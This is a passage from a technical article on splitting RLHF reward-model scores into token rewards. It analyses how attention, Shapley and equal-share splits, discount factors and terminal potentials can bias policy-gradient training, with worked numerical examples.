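A method can raise its average over all of training by improving early as well as by ending high. On film reviews, ABC reached the sparse runs' best reward in fewer than half the steps, and it also appeared to settle at a higher level. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77 gain over the sparse reward, so most of the benefit there came from spreading the reward out and little from weighting tokens by the reward model's attention.

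Chan and colleagues did not expect large differences in final performance, because the optimal policies are the same. They attribute the differences they found to easier optimisation, which may lead to a better local optimum (a policy that small changes can't improve).

On film reviews, the sweep over w used ten runs per setting. The reward rose steadily with w, and the gain over the sparse reward was statistically significant for every w above 0.1. Another variant took the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. It did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the sparse reward, which suggests that the reward model's attention contributed useful information on this task.

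Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training on the sparse reward became less stable as the reviews grew longer, and some runs reached a good policy and then lost it. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. All the methods with token rewards stayed stable, including splitting the reward equally. They did not search extensively for better training settings, so different settings might have stabilized the sparse runs.

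ABC also earned more reward than the sparse scheme at almost every level of KL divergence from the reference model, so its lead did not come simply from moving further from that model. On dialogue, ABC's response beat the sparse model's in 69.3 ± 1.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic evaluator that uses a language model as the judge.

Chan and colleagues suggest that ABC helps by making the value network's task easier, and they report a much lower value loss (the network's squared prediction error) on dialogue. Part of that drop is automatic. Once a response has received half of its score, the network only has to predict the other half, and a 10 percent error on half the score, when squared, is a quarter as large as a 10 percent error on the full score. A lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the network has become better at judging prefixes.

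Later comparisons were less favourable to ABC, which scored below the sparse reward in all four of RED's tests with PPO and on one of SCAR's three tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights did not reflect what determined the reward model's score, and so gave the policy a misleading training signal.

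## Equal shares: how a preserved total can still misdirect learning

The simplest way to split a score is to divide it equally among the tokens, so that each token in a response of T tokens with score R receives R / T. Both Chan et al. and Cao et al. used this split as a baseline for their own schemes. In SCAR's tests, it did better than the sparse reward on two tasks and worse on the third.

The shares add up to R for every response, so at γ = 1 return equivalence keeps the optimal policies the same. But a token's share depends on the response's final score and length, so nobody can compute it when the model chooses the token. Equal shares are therefore hindsight token rewards, like Shapley and attention splits. For example, ignoring commas but counting the stop token, "Yes, he was" has four tokens and scores 0.8, so "Yes" receives 0.2. "Yes, he was, in 1950" has six tokens and scores −0.4,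 so "Yes" receives −0.4 / 6, or about −0.07.

Return equivalence establishes which policy is best, but it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will move towards that policy. An algorithm that judges each token by its reward-to-go can move away from the best policy when the token rewards depend on hindsight.

### What the reward-to-go leaves out

The derivation below applies the standard policy-gradient formula to these splits. It does not come from a published analysis of them.

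Let G be the return of a response at γ = 1. For the token at position t, let P be the sum of the rewards on earlier tokens and W the reward-to-go, so that G = P + W. The exact gradient of the expected return is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

Σ ∇ log π(a | s) × G,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response, and a is the token chosen at prefix s. Most policy-gradient methods replace G with W, on the grounds that a token cannot influence the rewards before it. Write p(s, a) for the average of P over all the responses in which the policy reaches s and then chooses a. At prefix s, the replacement leaves out

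Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) p(s, a) = Σ ∇π(a | s) p(s, a),

where the sums now run over all possible next tokens.

With causal token rewards, the prefix determines every earlier reward, so p(s, a) is the same for every a and moves outside the sum. The remaining sum is the gradient of 1, which is zero. Dropping P therefore does not change the expected gradient, and it makes the updates less noisy. With hindsight token rewards, the choice of a changes the rewards of earlier tokens, so p(s, a) varies with a and the omitted term is generally not zero. The reward-to-go then gives a biased estimate of the gradient, and more samples do not remove the bias.

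The estimate stays unbiased if the earlier rewards have the same average whichever token comes next. The random noise that Li and colleagues added to RED's rewards met this condition because it averaged zero for every response. The KL penalty doesn't bias the estimate either, because each token's penalty depends only on that token and the prefix.

PPO subtracts a critic's estimate (the output of its value network) from the reward-to-go, but this does not restore the omitted term. The critic sees only the prefix, so it acts as a baseline and its average effect on the update is zero. The omitted term matters precisely because it differs between tokens. Even a perfect critic would give each token the credit

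[Q(s, a) − p(s, a)] − [the policy's average of Q − p at s],

where Q is the expected full return. PPO's setting λ, which mixes observed rewards with the critic's estimates, does not help. If the critic predicts the reward-to-go exactly, every value of λ gives the same average credit.

### A reversed preference

Suppose the model has written the token A and must now choose between A and B as the second and last token. The response AA is better, but its split puts most of the reward on the first token.

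| Response | Score | Reward on first token | Reward on second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| AB | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both rows add up to the score, so return equivalence holds. At the second token, however, the reward-to-go is 0.10 for A and 0.60 for B. The algorithm therefore raises the probability of B, although A leads to the better response, with a full return of 1.0 compared with 0.8 for B. The ranking reverses because the reward-to-go excludes the first token's reward, which is 0.70 higher when A follows.

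If the policy chooses A and B equally often, a critic learns to predict the average reward-to-go, 0.35. The credit is then −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B, so the update still favours B.

Without a KL penalty, training would continue until the policy almost always chose B. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives the two tokens equal probability, the optimal policy chooses A 60 percent of the time, but the reward-to-go algorithm would settle on choosing B 73 percent of the time.

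The first token's reward-to-go is the whole return, but later mistakes still affect it. Suppose the model could also open with C, and every response that begins with C scores 0.9. Once the policy usually follows A with B, opening with A returns about 0.8, so training shifts the opening towards C. The best response, AA, becomes rare because the policy rarely chooses A at either step.

Mixing in the sparse reward reduces the error in proportion. With weight w on the split, the reward-to-go favours A by 0.2 − 0.7w, so the preference reverses once w exceeds about 0.29. Adjusting the last token's reward to make the total exact would repair rounding or software errors in SCAR, but it does not help here because the totals are already exact.

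### Equal shares favour longer responses

Equal shares produce the same kind of error because responses can differ in length. Suppose the model has written one token and can finish either with one more token, for a score of 1.0, or with three more, for a score of 0.9.

| Response | Score | Share per token | Left to collect after the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
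| 4 tokens | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |

The longer response is worse but has the higher reward-to-go. In general, after k tokens the remaining reward is

R × (1 − k / T).

After the same number of tokens, a longer response has a larger fraction of its score remaining, because equal shares spread the score over more tokens.

The effect is greatest when the model can choose to stop. Suppose it has written 99 tokens and could end with a stop token for a score of 1.0. The stop token would receive 1/100 of the score, or 0.01. If the model instead continues to 200 tokens and scores only 0.1, the remaining 101 tokens receive 0.0505 between them. Continuing therefore has about five times the reward-to-go of stopping, even though it earns a tenth of the score.

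The direction reverses for negative scores. At the same point, stopping with a score of −1.0 gives a return of −0.01, while continuing to 200 tokens and scoring −0.1 gives −0.0505, so the algorithm favours the worse response because it is shorter. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its predictions, so an arbitrary choice of zero point can determine whether equal shares favour long or short responses.

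If all responses have the same length, the factor 1 − k / T is the same for every choice at a given prefix, so equal shares no longer reverse any preference. But they still shrink the reward-to-go as the response proceeds. The last of 100 tokens receives a hundredth of the score but incurs the full KL penalty, which is equivalent to multiplying β by 100 for that decision. The policy then stays much closer to the reference model on late tokens than the optimal policy would.

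### Shapley and attention splits

The two dated answers from the earlier sections show the same shrinkage. "Yes, he was, in 1950" scores −0.4 and "Yes, he was, in 1928" scores 0.9, a gap of 1.3. SCAR gives the two dates −0.85 and 0.15, so the reward-to-go at the choice of date differs by only 1.0. The missing 0.3 is the difference in the opening's reward, which is 0.45 in the 1950 answer and 0.75 in the 1928 answer. The table also shows the attention split, using the earlier invented shares and full weight on the split, and equal shares, counting the opening and the date as one token each. The last column gives the probability that a policy trained on rewards-to-go would settle at, with β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives the dates equal probability.

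| Scheme | Gap in reward-to-go | Probability of 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1.30 | 93% |
| Shapley values | 1.00 | 88% |
| Attention weights | 0.73 | 81% |
| Equal shares | 0.65 | 79% |

All four schemes favour the right date and would lead to it without a KL penalty, but with the penalty, only the sparse reward leads to the optimal policy.

Shapley values can also reverse a preference. When a response has two units, the reward-to-go of the last unit is half of

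(score of the response − score of the opening alone) + score of the ending alone.

Suppose the opening alone scores 0.7. One ending scores 0.1 alone but raises the response to 0.9, and another scores 0.5 alone but leaves the response at 0.7. The endings' Shapley values are 0.15 and 0.25, so the worse ending receives more credit. The second ending could get these scores if it reads well by itself but contradicts the opening.

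Attention weights reverse a preference when the worse response has a larger share of its attention on the ending. In the earlier example of averaged attention rewards, a response that scored 0.9 received less reward on its ending than one that scored 0.5. A learner that uses rewards-to-go makes the same mistake even without averaging.

Scoring intermediate steps confines this bias to choices within a step. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, the reward model scores each step of a solution from the text up to the end of that step, and only that step's tokens share the result. A token's reward can therefore depend on later tokens in its own step but not on later steps.

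The size of the bias in real training is unknown. Neither ABC's experiments nor SCAR's measured it, and their final scores cannot isolate it, since a split can speed up learning and bias it at the same time. A direct test would compute the average update on the same batch of responses from rewards-to-go and from full returns, then compare the directions. For equal shares, one could also check whether the trained policy produces longer responses than one trained on the sparse reward.

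### What the literature on redistribution says about causality

Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as causal if a step's expected reward, given the whole episode, depends only on what has happened up to that step. Their theorem that redistribution preserves the optimal policies does not require this property. They conclude from it that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning". This conclusion is too strong for hindsight rewards, as AA and AB show.

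They do discuss one non-causal case, called look-ahead advice, in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. At γ = 1, the reward for a step is

Φ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, current action).

This depends on an action the agent has not yet chosen, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that look-ahead advice cannot be used directly to select the best action. As derived above, the reward-to-go omits the earlier rewards, which add up to Φ(current state, current action) minus a constant. The learner could add this amount back because it is known here, but for Shapley or attention splits, someone would have to estimate it separately for every possible next token.

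Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest treating the reward as random when a redistribution method uses later information, and they object only to the extra variance. But the learner then responds to each token's average reward, and these averages need not add up to the original score. In the two-token example, the first A earns 0.55 on average when both continuations are equally likely, so the totals become 0.65 for AA and 1.15 for AB. A reward-to-go update under hindsight rewards is, on average, the correct update for these averaged rewards. The task has therefore changed, though the extra randomness makes the change hard to see.

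*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, states the limit more carefully. Their method trains language models on tasks with several rounds of interaction. After a round, the model rescores its tokens with task instructions added to its input. Each token's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the average for that round, and the rewards in a round add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that these rewards can be written as differences in potential along one sampled response, but say that policy invariance "would require a fixed Markov potential", meaning one that depends only on the current state.

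### Weighting by the full return

Using the full return G instead of W for every token restores the omitted term. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if two reward schemes give every complete episode the same expected return, they also give the same expected full return after any partial episode. Comparing the possible next tokens by their expected full return is therefore correct at every prefix.

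*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with answers that a program can check, proves that subtracting a baseline from the full reward still gives an unbiased gradient from a single response, provided the baseline is fixed before the response is sampled. The method uses the average reward of earlier responses as its baseline.

However, full-return weighting cancels the split. Both tokens of AA receive 1.0 no matter how the scheme divides the score, just as they would under the sparse reward. Zhang and colleagues observe that summing the rewards over a response removes the token signal in their own method, so they use a separate calculation to vary the update between tokens. Full-return weighting also brings back the problem that splitting was meant to fix. *S2T-RLHF* points out that when the whole score comes at the end and the critic's estimates are small in comparison, most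 tokens in a response receive credit of the same sign, whatever each one contributed.

Multiplying the full return by hindsight weights reintroduces the bias. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* uses the completed response to give each token a weight between 0 and 1, but its proof covers the unweighted gradient. Suppose subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the returns leaves 0.5 for AA and 0.3 for AB, and the second token has a weight of 0.1 in AA and 0.6 in AB. The weighted credits are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which again favour B.

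### Making the rewards causal

One could instead average each token's hindsight reward over many responses and reward the token with that average. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) does this for reinforcement learning in general, rewarding an action in a given state with the average return of the episodes that contain that state-action pair. In its worked example, one of four equally likely two-step episodes returns 3 and the others return 1. After averaging, the best episode receives a total of 4, but the other three receive 3, 3 and 2 even though their original returns were equal.

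In the length example, if both endings are equally likely, averaging the equal shares gives the first token a reward of (0.5 + 0.225) / 2 = 0.3625. The totals become 0.86 for the short response and 1.04 for the long one. The rewards are now causal, so the reward-to-go is unbiased, but for a different task in which the long response, originally the worse one, has the higher total.

In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) train a reward function whose values should add up to the episode's return. The function takes only the current state and action, so in text generation its rewards would be causal. The guarantee then depends on how closely the sums match the original scores. To save computation, they estimate each sum from a random subset of steps. They prove that smaller subsets add a penalty on differences between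 the rewards within an episode, and that this penalty disappears when every step is used. With one step per subset and episodes of equal length, the best-fitting function is the averaged equal share.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al.) keeps rewards causal and their total exact by rewarding changes in the predicted return and adding a final reward for any remaining difference from the true return. In text, the earlier rewards then add up to the current prefix's prediction, which is the same whichever token comes next, so the omitted term is zero. RED avoids the bias for the same reason. If the prediction after the first A is 0.9, the average of the two scores, the second token receives 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The rewards-to-go correctly differ by 0.2 in favour of A. A poor prediction would add noise without changing that difference.

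Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without this redistribution on 52 Atari games. PPO with redistribution learned faster on 32 games and finished with a higher average score on 29. The experiment compared prediction differences with the original game rewards, not with hindsight splits.

Using hindsight does not always cause bias. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) discusses a method that divides a token's probability given the outcome by its ordinary probability at that prefix. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability of the outcome after choosing the token, divided by the probability of the outcome before the choice. For answers marked 1 or 0, a correct outcome therefore gives a ratio of Q / V, which ranks tokens in the same order as their expected returns. Estimating this ratio is difficult because it would require either sampling continuations for alternative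 tokens at the same prefix or training another model.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) adapts *RUDDER* to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. It divides the reasoning into segments and, after each one, uses the language model itself to compute the probabilities of a reference answer and a reference solution. A segment's raw credit is the change in those probabilities. This method needs no extra text generation, but it needs reference solutions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be badly wrong when a problem has several very different solutions.

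Their algorithm ends by normalising the credits over the whole response, which could reintroduce hindsight by making a segment's credit depend on later segments. Suppose two correct solutions share a first segment with a raw credit of 0.5, and their last segments have raw credits of 0.3 and 0.1. If normalising means dividing by the sum, the first segment receives 0.63 in one solution and 0.83 in the other, and the last segments receive 0.37 and 0.17. An algorithm using rewards-to-go would then prefer one correct solution to the other. Keeping the raw credits and adding the remainder to the last segment would preserve both the total and causality.

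## What discounting does to the guarantee

The argument for Shapley, attention and equal-share splits relies on the sum of a response's token rewards, which equals the return only when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, a reward is worth more the earlier it arrives, so moving part of a positive score from the last token to an earlier one raises the return. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds because the 1999 theorem also covers discounted returns, but the shaping term must use the same γ as the return.

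### How discounting changes the goal

Discounting can change which response is best before anyone splits a reward. Take γ = 0.99, a common value in other areas of reinforcement learning, and two responses to the same prompt. One has 50 tokens and scores 4, and the other has 200 tokens and scores 8. Under the sparse reward, the scores arrive after 49 and 199 steps, so the returns are

0.99⁴⁹ × 4 ≈ 2.4 and 0.99¹⁹⁹ × 8 ≈ 1.1.

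The short response has the higher discounted score, although the reward model scores the long one higher. At this γ, discounting halves a score every 69 tokens, so a response with twice the score has the higher discounted score only if it is fewer than 69 tokens longer.

The result also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale. Subtracting 10 from every score changes none of the model's predictions about human preferences. But the two responses then score −6 and −2, with returns of about −3.7 and −0.3, so the long response now has the higher return. Discounting shrinks delayed penalties as well as delayed rewards, so it favours short responses when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative.

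A KL penalty adds another distortion. At the first of 200 tokens, a difference in the final score counts for only 13.5 percent of its size, while that token's own penalty counts in full. If the first token were the policy's only choice, this would have the same effect as multiplying β by 7.4 for that token. The policy would stay close to the reference model at the start of long responses, where one word can determine the rest of the answer.

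The theorem still holds, because it compares a discounted task with the same task plus shaping. If the wrong response already has the higher return in the discounted task, correct shaping preserves that ranking.

### Matching the discount factors

The bonus that the theorem covers is γΦ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix). *RED* pays the plain difference between prefix scores, which is

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

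The last term adds a reward at every step for being at a high-scoring prefix. With γ = 0.99 and prefix scores of about 4, this reward is 0.04 per token. After discounting, it adds roughly 1.6 to the return of a 50-token response and 3.5 to that of a 200-token response, and the total approaches 4 as the response gets longer. If the prefix scores are negative, the term penalises every token and favours stopping early.

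The payments can make a policy prefer a response that is worse both with and without discounting. Suppose the bare prompt scores 0. A 200-token response reaches a prefix score of 4 on its first token and stays there until its last token, which is a mistake and lowers the score to 1. A 50-token response stays at 0 until its last token raises the score to 3.

| Reward scheme | Long response (score 1) | Short response (score 3) |
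|---|---|---|
| Sparse, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Sparse, γ = 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Plain differences, γ = 0.99 | 3.59 | 1.83 |
| Discounted differences, γ = 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.83 |

With plain differences, the long response receives 4 immediately and loses 3 for its mistake 199 steps later, when discounting reduces that loss to 0.41. The discounted differences in the last row remove this advantage. Each of the 198 tokens that leave the prefix score at 4 now receives 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04. These small penalties and the final loss reduce the return to exactly what the sparse reward gives.

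To use RED's idea with γ < 1, one would therefore reward every token except the last with γ × (next prefix score) − (current prefix score), and the last token with the final score minus the preceding prefix score. The rewards remain causal. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, provided the return discounts the penalty at the same rate.

Li and colleagues define γ as at least 0 and strictly below 1, but their formula for the token reward has no γ, and they add up the rewards "without discounting". In their appendix, they prove invariance for a shaping term that does contain γ. Under their definition of γ, the token rewards they use therefore differ from those in the proof. The mismatch is harmless in their experiments because they trained with γ = 1, where the two formulas agree.

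The opposite mismatch occurs when the return uses γ = 1 but the code uses a textbook shaping term with γ = 0.99. Each token's reward is then too low by 0.01 × Φ(next). At prefix scores of about 4, the total shortfall is about 2 over 50 tokens and 8 over 200, and it has no upper limit because the return doesn't discount the losses.

### Splits that preserve only the plain total

Equal shares of the two scores in the first example are 4/50 = 0.08 and 8/200 = 0.04 per token. Discounting multiplies the share of the token at position t, counting from zero, by 0.99^t, and the returns become

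0.08 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 3.2 and 0.04 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 3.5.

The long response now has the higher discounted return, whereas the short one did under the sparse reward at the same γ. The shares still add up to 4 and 8, but return equivalence requires the discounted totals to stay the same, and redistribution has changed them.

In this case the split happens to restore the reward model's preference. Equal shares arrive throughout the response instead of all at the end, so discounting reduces their total less than it reduces the sparse reward. The table gives the score a 200-token response needs to beat a 50-token response that scores 4.

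| Reward scheme | Score needed |
|---|---|
| γ = 1, sparse or split | above 4 |
| γ = 0.99, equal shares | above 7.3 |
| γ = 0.99, sparse | above 18.1 |

The three rows describe three different tasks, so a team that switched from sparse rewards to equal shares at γ = 0.99 would weaken a length penalty while believing it had changed only the speed of learning.

Splits with uneven weights can misrank responses even of equal length. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each. The better one scores 8, and an attention split puts nearly all the weight on token 150. The worse one scores 5, with nearly all the weight on token 50. At γ = 0.99, their returns are about 0.99¹⁴⁹ × 8 = 1.8 and 0.99⁴⁹ × 5 = 3.1. The sparse reward ranks the two correctly at any γ above zero because it discounts both scores equally. The split reverses the ranking because the reward model attended to an earlier part of the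 worse response.

The correction is to multiply each share by γ raised to the number of steps remaining. In a response of T tokens, the token at position t has T − 1 − t steps left, so its contribution to the return is

γ^t × (share × γ^(T − 1 − t)) = share × γ^(T − 1).

The position t cancels out, so each share of the score is now discounted as if it arrived on the last token. If the shares add up to the score, the return equals that of the sparse reward. For the 50-token response, the corrected rewards rise from 0.049 on the first token to 0.08 on the last. Their plain sum is about 3.2, and their discounted sum is 2.4, which matches the return of the sparse reward. The 200-token response again has a return of 1.1.

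This correction suits hindsight splits, which are already computed after the response is complete. It would make a causal scheme non-causal, because it depends on how many steps remain, which is unknown when the policy chooses a token. RED should use the discounted differences instead. The correction also doesn't remove the bias described in the section on equal shares. After k tokens, the reward-to-go is still the sparse one multiplied by 1 − k/T.

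One could also leave the early rewards unchanged and adjust only the last token's reward to correct the return. This works well at γ = 1. With discounting, the last reward loses much more value than the early ones, so offsetting them takes a larger adjustment. In the 200-token response with 0.04 on each earlier token, the last reward would have to be about −17.6. The discounted return would be exact, but a value network would have to predict a large penalty at the end of a good response.

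### A potential built from discounted length

For *Length Value Model*, discounting is part of the design. The paper trains a network to predict how much of a response is still to come. Each token carries a reward of −(1 − γ), and with n tokens left, the discounted sum of these rewards is

−(1 − γⁿ).

The value is near 0 when the response is about to end and approaches −1 when many tokens remain. The network can therefore represent lengths from a few tokens to more than 32,000 on one bounded scale. The researchers set γ so that the value at the 99th-percentile length is −0.99. If that length is about 460 tokens, γ is 0.99, and if it is 10,000 tokens, γ is 0.9995.

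The paper proposes using the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of the response. It states that the return and the shaping term must use the same discount factor. The proposal is theoretical, since the researchers used the network only to guide finished language models and did not train a policy with it.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the network predicts 100 more tokens at some prefix, so that Φ = −0.634. After the next token, the response might have 49, 99 or 199 tokens left. If the network's predictions are exact from then on, as the table assumes, every later token earns a bonus of 0.01.

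| Tokens left after the choice | Bonus for the choice | Total bonus if the return uses γ = 0.99 | Total bonus if the return uses γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.249 | 0.634 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.634 | 1.00 |
| 199 | −0.222 | 0.634 | 1.77 |

A token that brings the end closer earns an immediate bonus, and one that postpones it incurs a penalty. When the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor, later bonuses make up the difference exactly, and response length doesn't affect the total shaping reward. If the shaping term is discounted but the return is not, as it usually isn't in RLHF, the total grows with length, so a bonus meant to mark progress towards the end would reward the policy for continuing to write.

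The repair does not require retraining the network, because the theorem accepts any fixed function of the prefix as a potential, regardless of how it was computed. A network trained with γ = 0.99 can therefore supply the potential for a task with γ = 1, provided the shaping term is Φ(next) − Φ(current). All three totals in the last column would then be 0.634.

*Length Value Model* distinguishes this use from one that makes the length reward part of the goal. The policy then maximises the task reward plus a multiple of the length reward, which intentionally shifts the optimum towards shorter responses. In the paper's formulas for that version, the task and length rewards have separate discount factors. These can differ because the length reward's γ only determines how the length penalty grows with each token.

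A designer who wants to penalise delay can also write the penalty into the final score and keep γ = 1. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) do this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* In their test environment, a model consults tools before it answers a question. A correct answer scores δ^C, where δ is a discount factor and C is the total cost of the tool calls, and a wrong answer scores zero. Because the penalty is part of the score, any split that preserves the undiscounted total preserves the penalty too. A split can also spread the penalty over the tokens with the rest of the score. This addresses an objection in *Length Value Model* to penalising length only at the end, which is that a learner has to trace the late penalty back through the whole response.

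### Discount factors in published work

The three main splitting schemes were all tested without discounting, so the problems above do not affect their published results. Their theoretical claims differ in the values of γ they allow.

| Scheme | γ in the definitions | γ in the argument for invariance | γ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED (Li and colleagues) | at least 0, below 1 | general, with a discounted shaping term | 1 |
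| SCAR (Cao and colleagues) | general, "typically" 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABC (Chan and colleagues) | above 0, up to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only Chan and colleagues limit their claim to the value of γ that their argument covers. Cao and colleagues state their theorem for any γ, but it is false for γ below 1 because a Shapley split can place credit early in one response and late in another. Both teams trained with TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, though Cao and colleagues used other code for summaries. Anyone who reuses these schemes in a program with a different γ needs to add the correction.

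PPO uses λ to mix observed rewards with the critic's estimates. Changing λ affects the updates when the critic is inexact, but it doesn't affect the return of any response or the optimal policy, because λ is not part of the objective.

Discounting is more common where agents act in simulated worlds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for grid puzzles and robot control, then trained the agents with PPO at γ = 0.99. They note that the generated rewards "do not enforce the discount correction", so the guarantee does not cover them. They also warn that bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

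Rewards without a guarantee can still help. On a puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 percent without shaping to 97.6 percent after the language model revised its reward function using training results. On a puzzle about avoiding lava, success fell from 64.4 percent without shaping to 38.2 percent with the model's first reward function, although results varied widely between runs. The generated rewards also differ from the potential-based form in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the missing discount.

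Wang and colleagues also use a simple check that flags a run if the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time. They call it a heuristic and found that it sometimes raises false alarms. A similar check for language models would plot the return from the token rewards against the reward model's score for the finished responses. If the return keeps rising while the scores stay flat and the responses grow longer, a bonus at every step is a likely cause.

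Wu and colleagues give a more general test for intermediate rewards, which applies even when those rewards are discounted and the final outcome is not. Every policy that is optimal for the intermediate rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point in the interaction, each action that is best for the intermediate rewards is also best for the outcome. The sparse reward at γ = 0.99 fails this test in the first example, because the response that scores 4 has a higher discounted return than the one that scores 8. Equal shares pass for that pair, but they would fail if the long response scored 7 instead of 8, because it needs a score above 7.3 to have the higher discounted return.

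## How a response ends: stop tokens, length limits and the terminal potential

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero, or the same for every response to a prompt, once the response has ended. A training program meets this condition through the reward on the last token, whose correct value depends on whether the response ended with a stop token, hit a length limit, or was only one turn of a longer conversation.

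### What the ending adds to the return

The 1999 theorem covers tasks that never end and tasks with a single absorbing state. Most training programs instead break experience into episodes, which can end in many different states. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Eck and colleagues with first noting, in 2016, that the guarantee does not carry over to such tasks. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identified the term responsible. For an episode that passes through the states s₀ to s_n,

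shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, but the middle term can differ because the policy's choices determine where the episode ends.

Suppose a designer wants the model to try more detailed answers and uses a potential that rises with detail. The potential is 0 for the question about Mickey Mouse, 0.5 at the end of "Yes, he was" and 2.0 at the end of "Yes, he was, in 1950". The table gives the returns at γ = 1.

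| Response | Score | Φ at the end | Return if Φ stays | Return if Φ drops to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, he was" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| "Yes, he was, in 1950" | −0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

If the potentials stay in the return, the answer with the wrong date scores higher. Grzes fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode. Forbes and colleagues point out that this also works when many states can end an episode and when episodes differ in length, as responses do.

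As Müller and Kudenko point out, no later step can cancel the last potential, so the last reward must cancel it.

At γ = 1, the terminal potential could be any constant, not just zero. With discounting, a nonzero constant changes the return by an amount that depends on the response's length. At γ = 0.99, for example, a terminal potential of 4 adds 0.99⁵⁰ × 4 ≈ 2.4 to the return of a 50-token response, but only 0.5 to that of a 200-token response.

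Müller and Kudenko found this mistake in earlier work on adding a constant c to every reward. Such a bonus is the shaping term for a constant potential of c / (γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, the bonus of 0.1 per token that made the model ramble corresponds to a potential of −10. In a task that never ended, every policy would gain 10 and the bonus would be harmless. A response ends, so its last token would have to receive a bonus of 10 to bring the potential from −10 back to zero. Every response would then gain 10, whatever its length. If the last token receives 0.1 like the others, a 50-token response gains 3.95 and a 200-token response gains 8.66.

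### The objection to a zero potential

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) do not accept the remedy. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, they train agents that first solve a simplified version of a task, such as one that tracks which room the agent is in instead of its exact position. The value of each state in the simplified task then serves as the potential in the full one.

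Their tasks pay a reward only for reaching a goal. With a terminal potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent came within a step of the goal or never left the start.

The same thing happens when a language model solves mathematics problems and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one wrong solution goes wrong only at the last step, from a prefix with a potential of 0.9, while another fails early and never gets above 0.1. If the prompt has a potential of zero, both solutions have a return of 0. The first accumulates a reward of 0.9 along the way, but the negative reward on its last token cancels it.

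Rewards-to-go don't help either, because all failed continuations of a prefix have the same reward-to-go, −Φ(prefix). An algorithm that adds up all later rewards therefore cannot use failures to learn which tokens made progress. Only an algorithm that relies partly on a value network can benefit, and only until the network has learned to predict the deduction at the end of the response. The objection is weaker when a reward model scores the responses, because bad responses then already differ in their scores.

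Cipollone and colleagues therefore leave the terminal potential in the return and accept that the best policy may change. Under their definitions, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal has a potential of 0, but a state next to the goal can have a potential of 1. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that end after 100 steps, an agent that waits next to the goal until time runs out gets a shaped return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.37, leaving out the Φ(s₀) subtracted in every episode. Suppose that trying to enter at step 50 works half the time and otherwise ends the episode at a potential of zero, a risk that the simplified task left out. The expected shaped return from trying is then 0.5 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.31, which is lower than the return from waiting, even though waiting gets no reward in the original task.

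To recover the optimal policy for the original task, Cipollone and colleagues run two learners. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses all the actions. The second learns from the same experience with the original rewards, and only its policy is kept at the end. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy if the learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose, provided that policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

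This remedy suits Q-learning better than RLHF. PPO learns from text that the policy has just produced, and it corrects only for small differences between the policy that wrote the text and the one being trained. A second learner would also require training a second language model. For most RLHF, the practical choice is between a zero terminal potential, which preserves the goal but gives no lasting credit for near misses, and a non-zero one, which gives that credit by changing the goal.

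### When the model chooses to stop

If the model produces the stop token, the last reward should be

score − Φ(prefix before the stop token).

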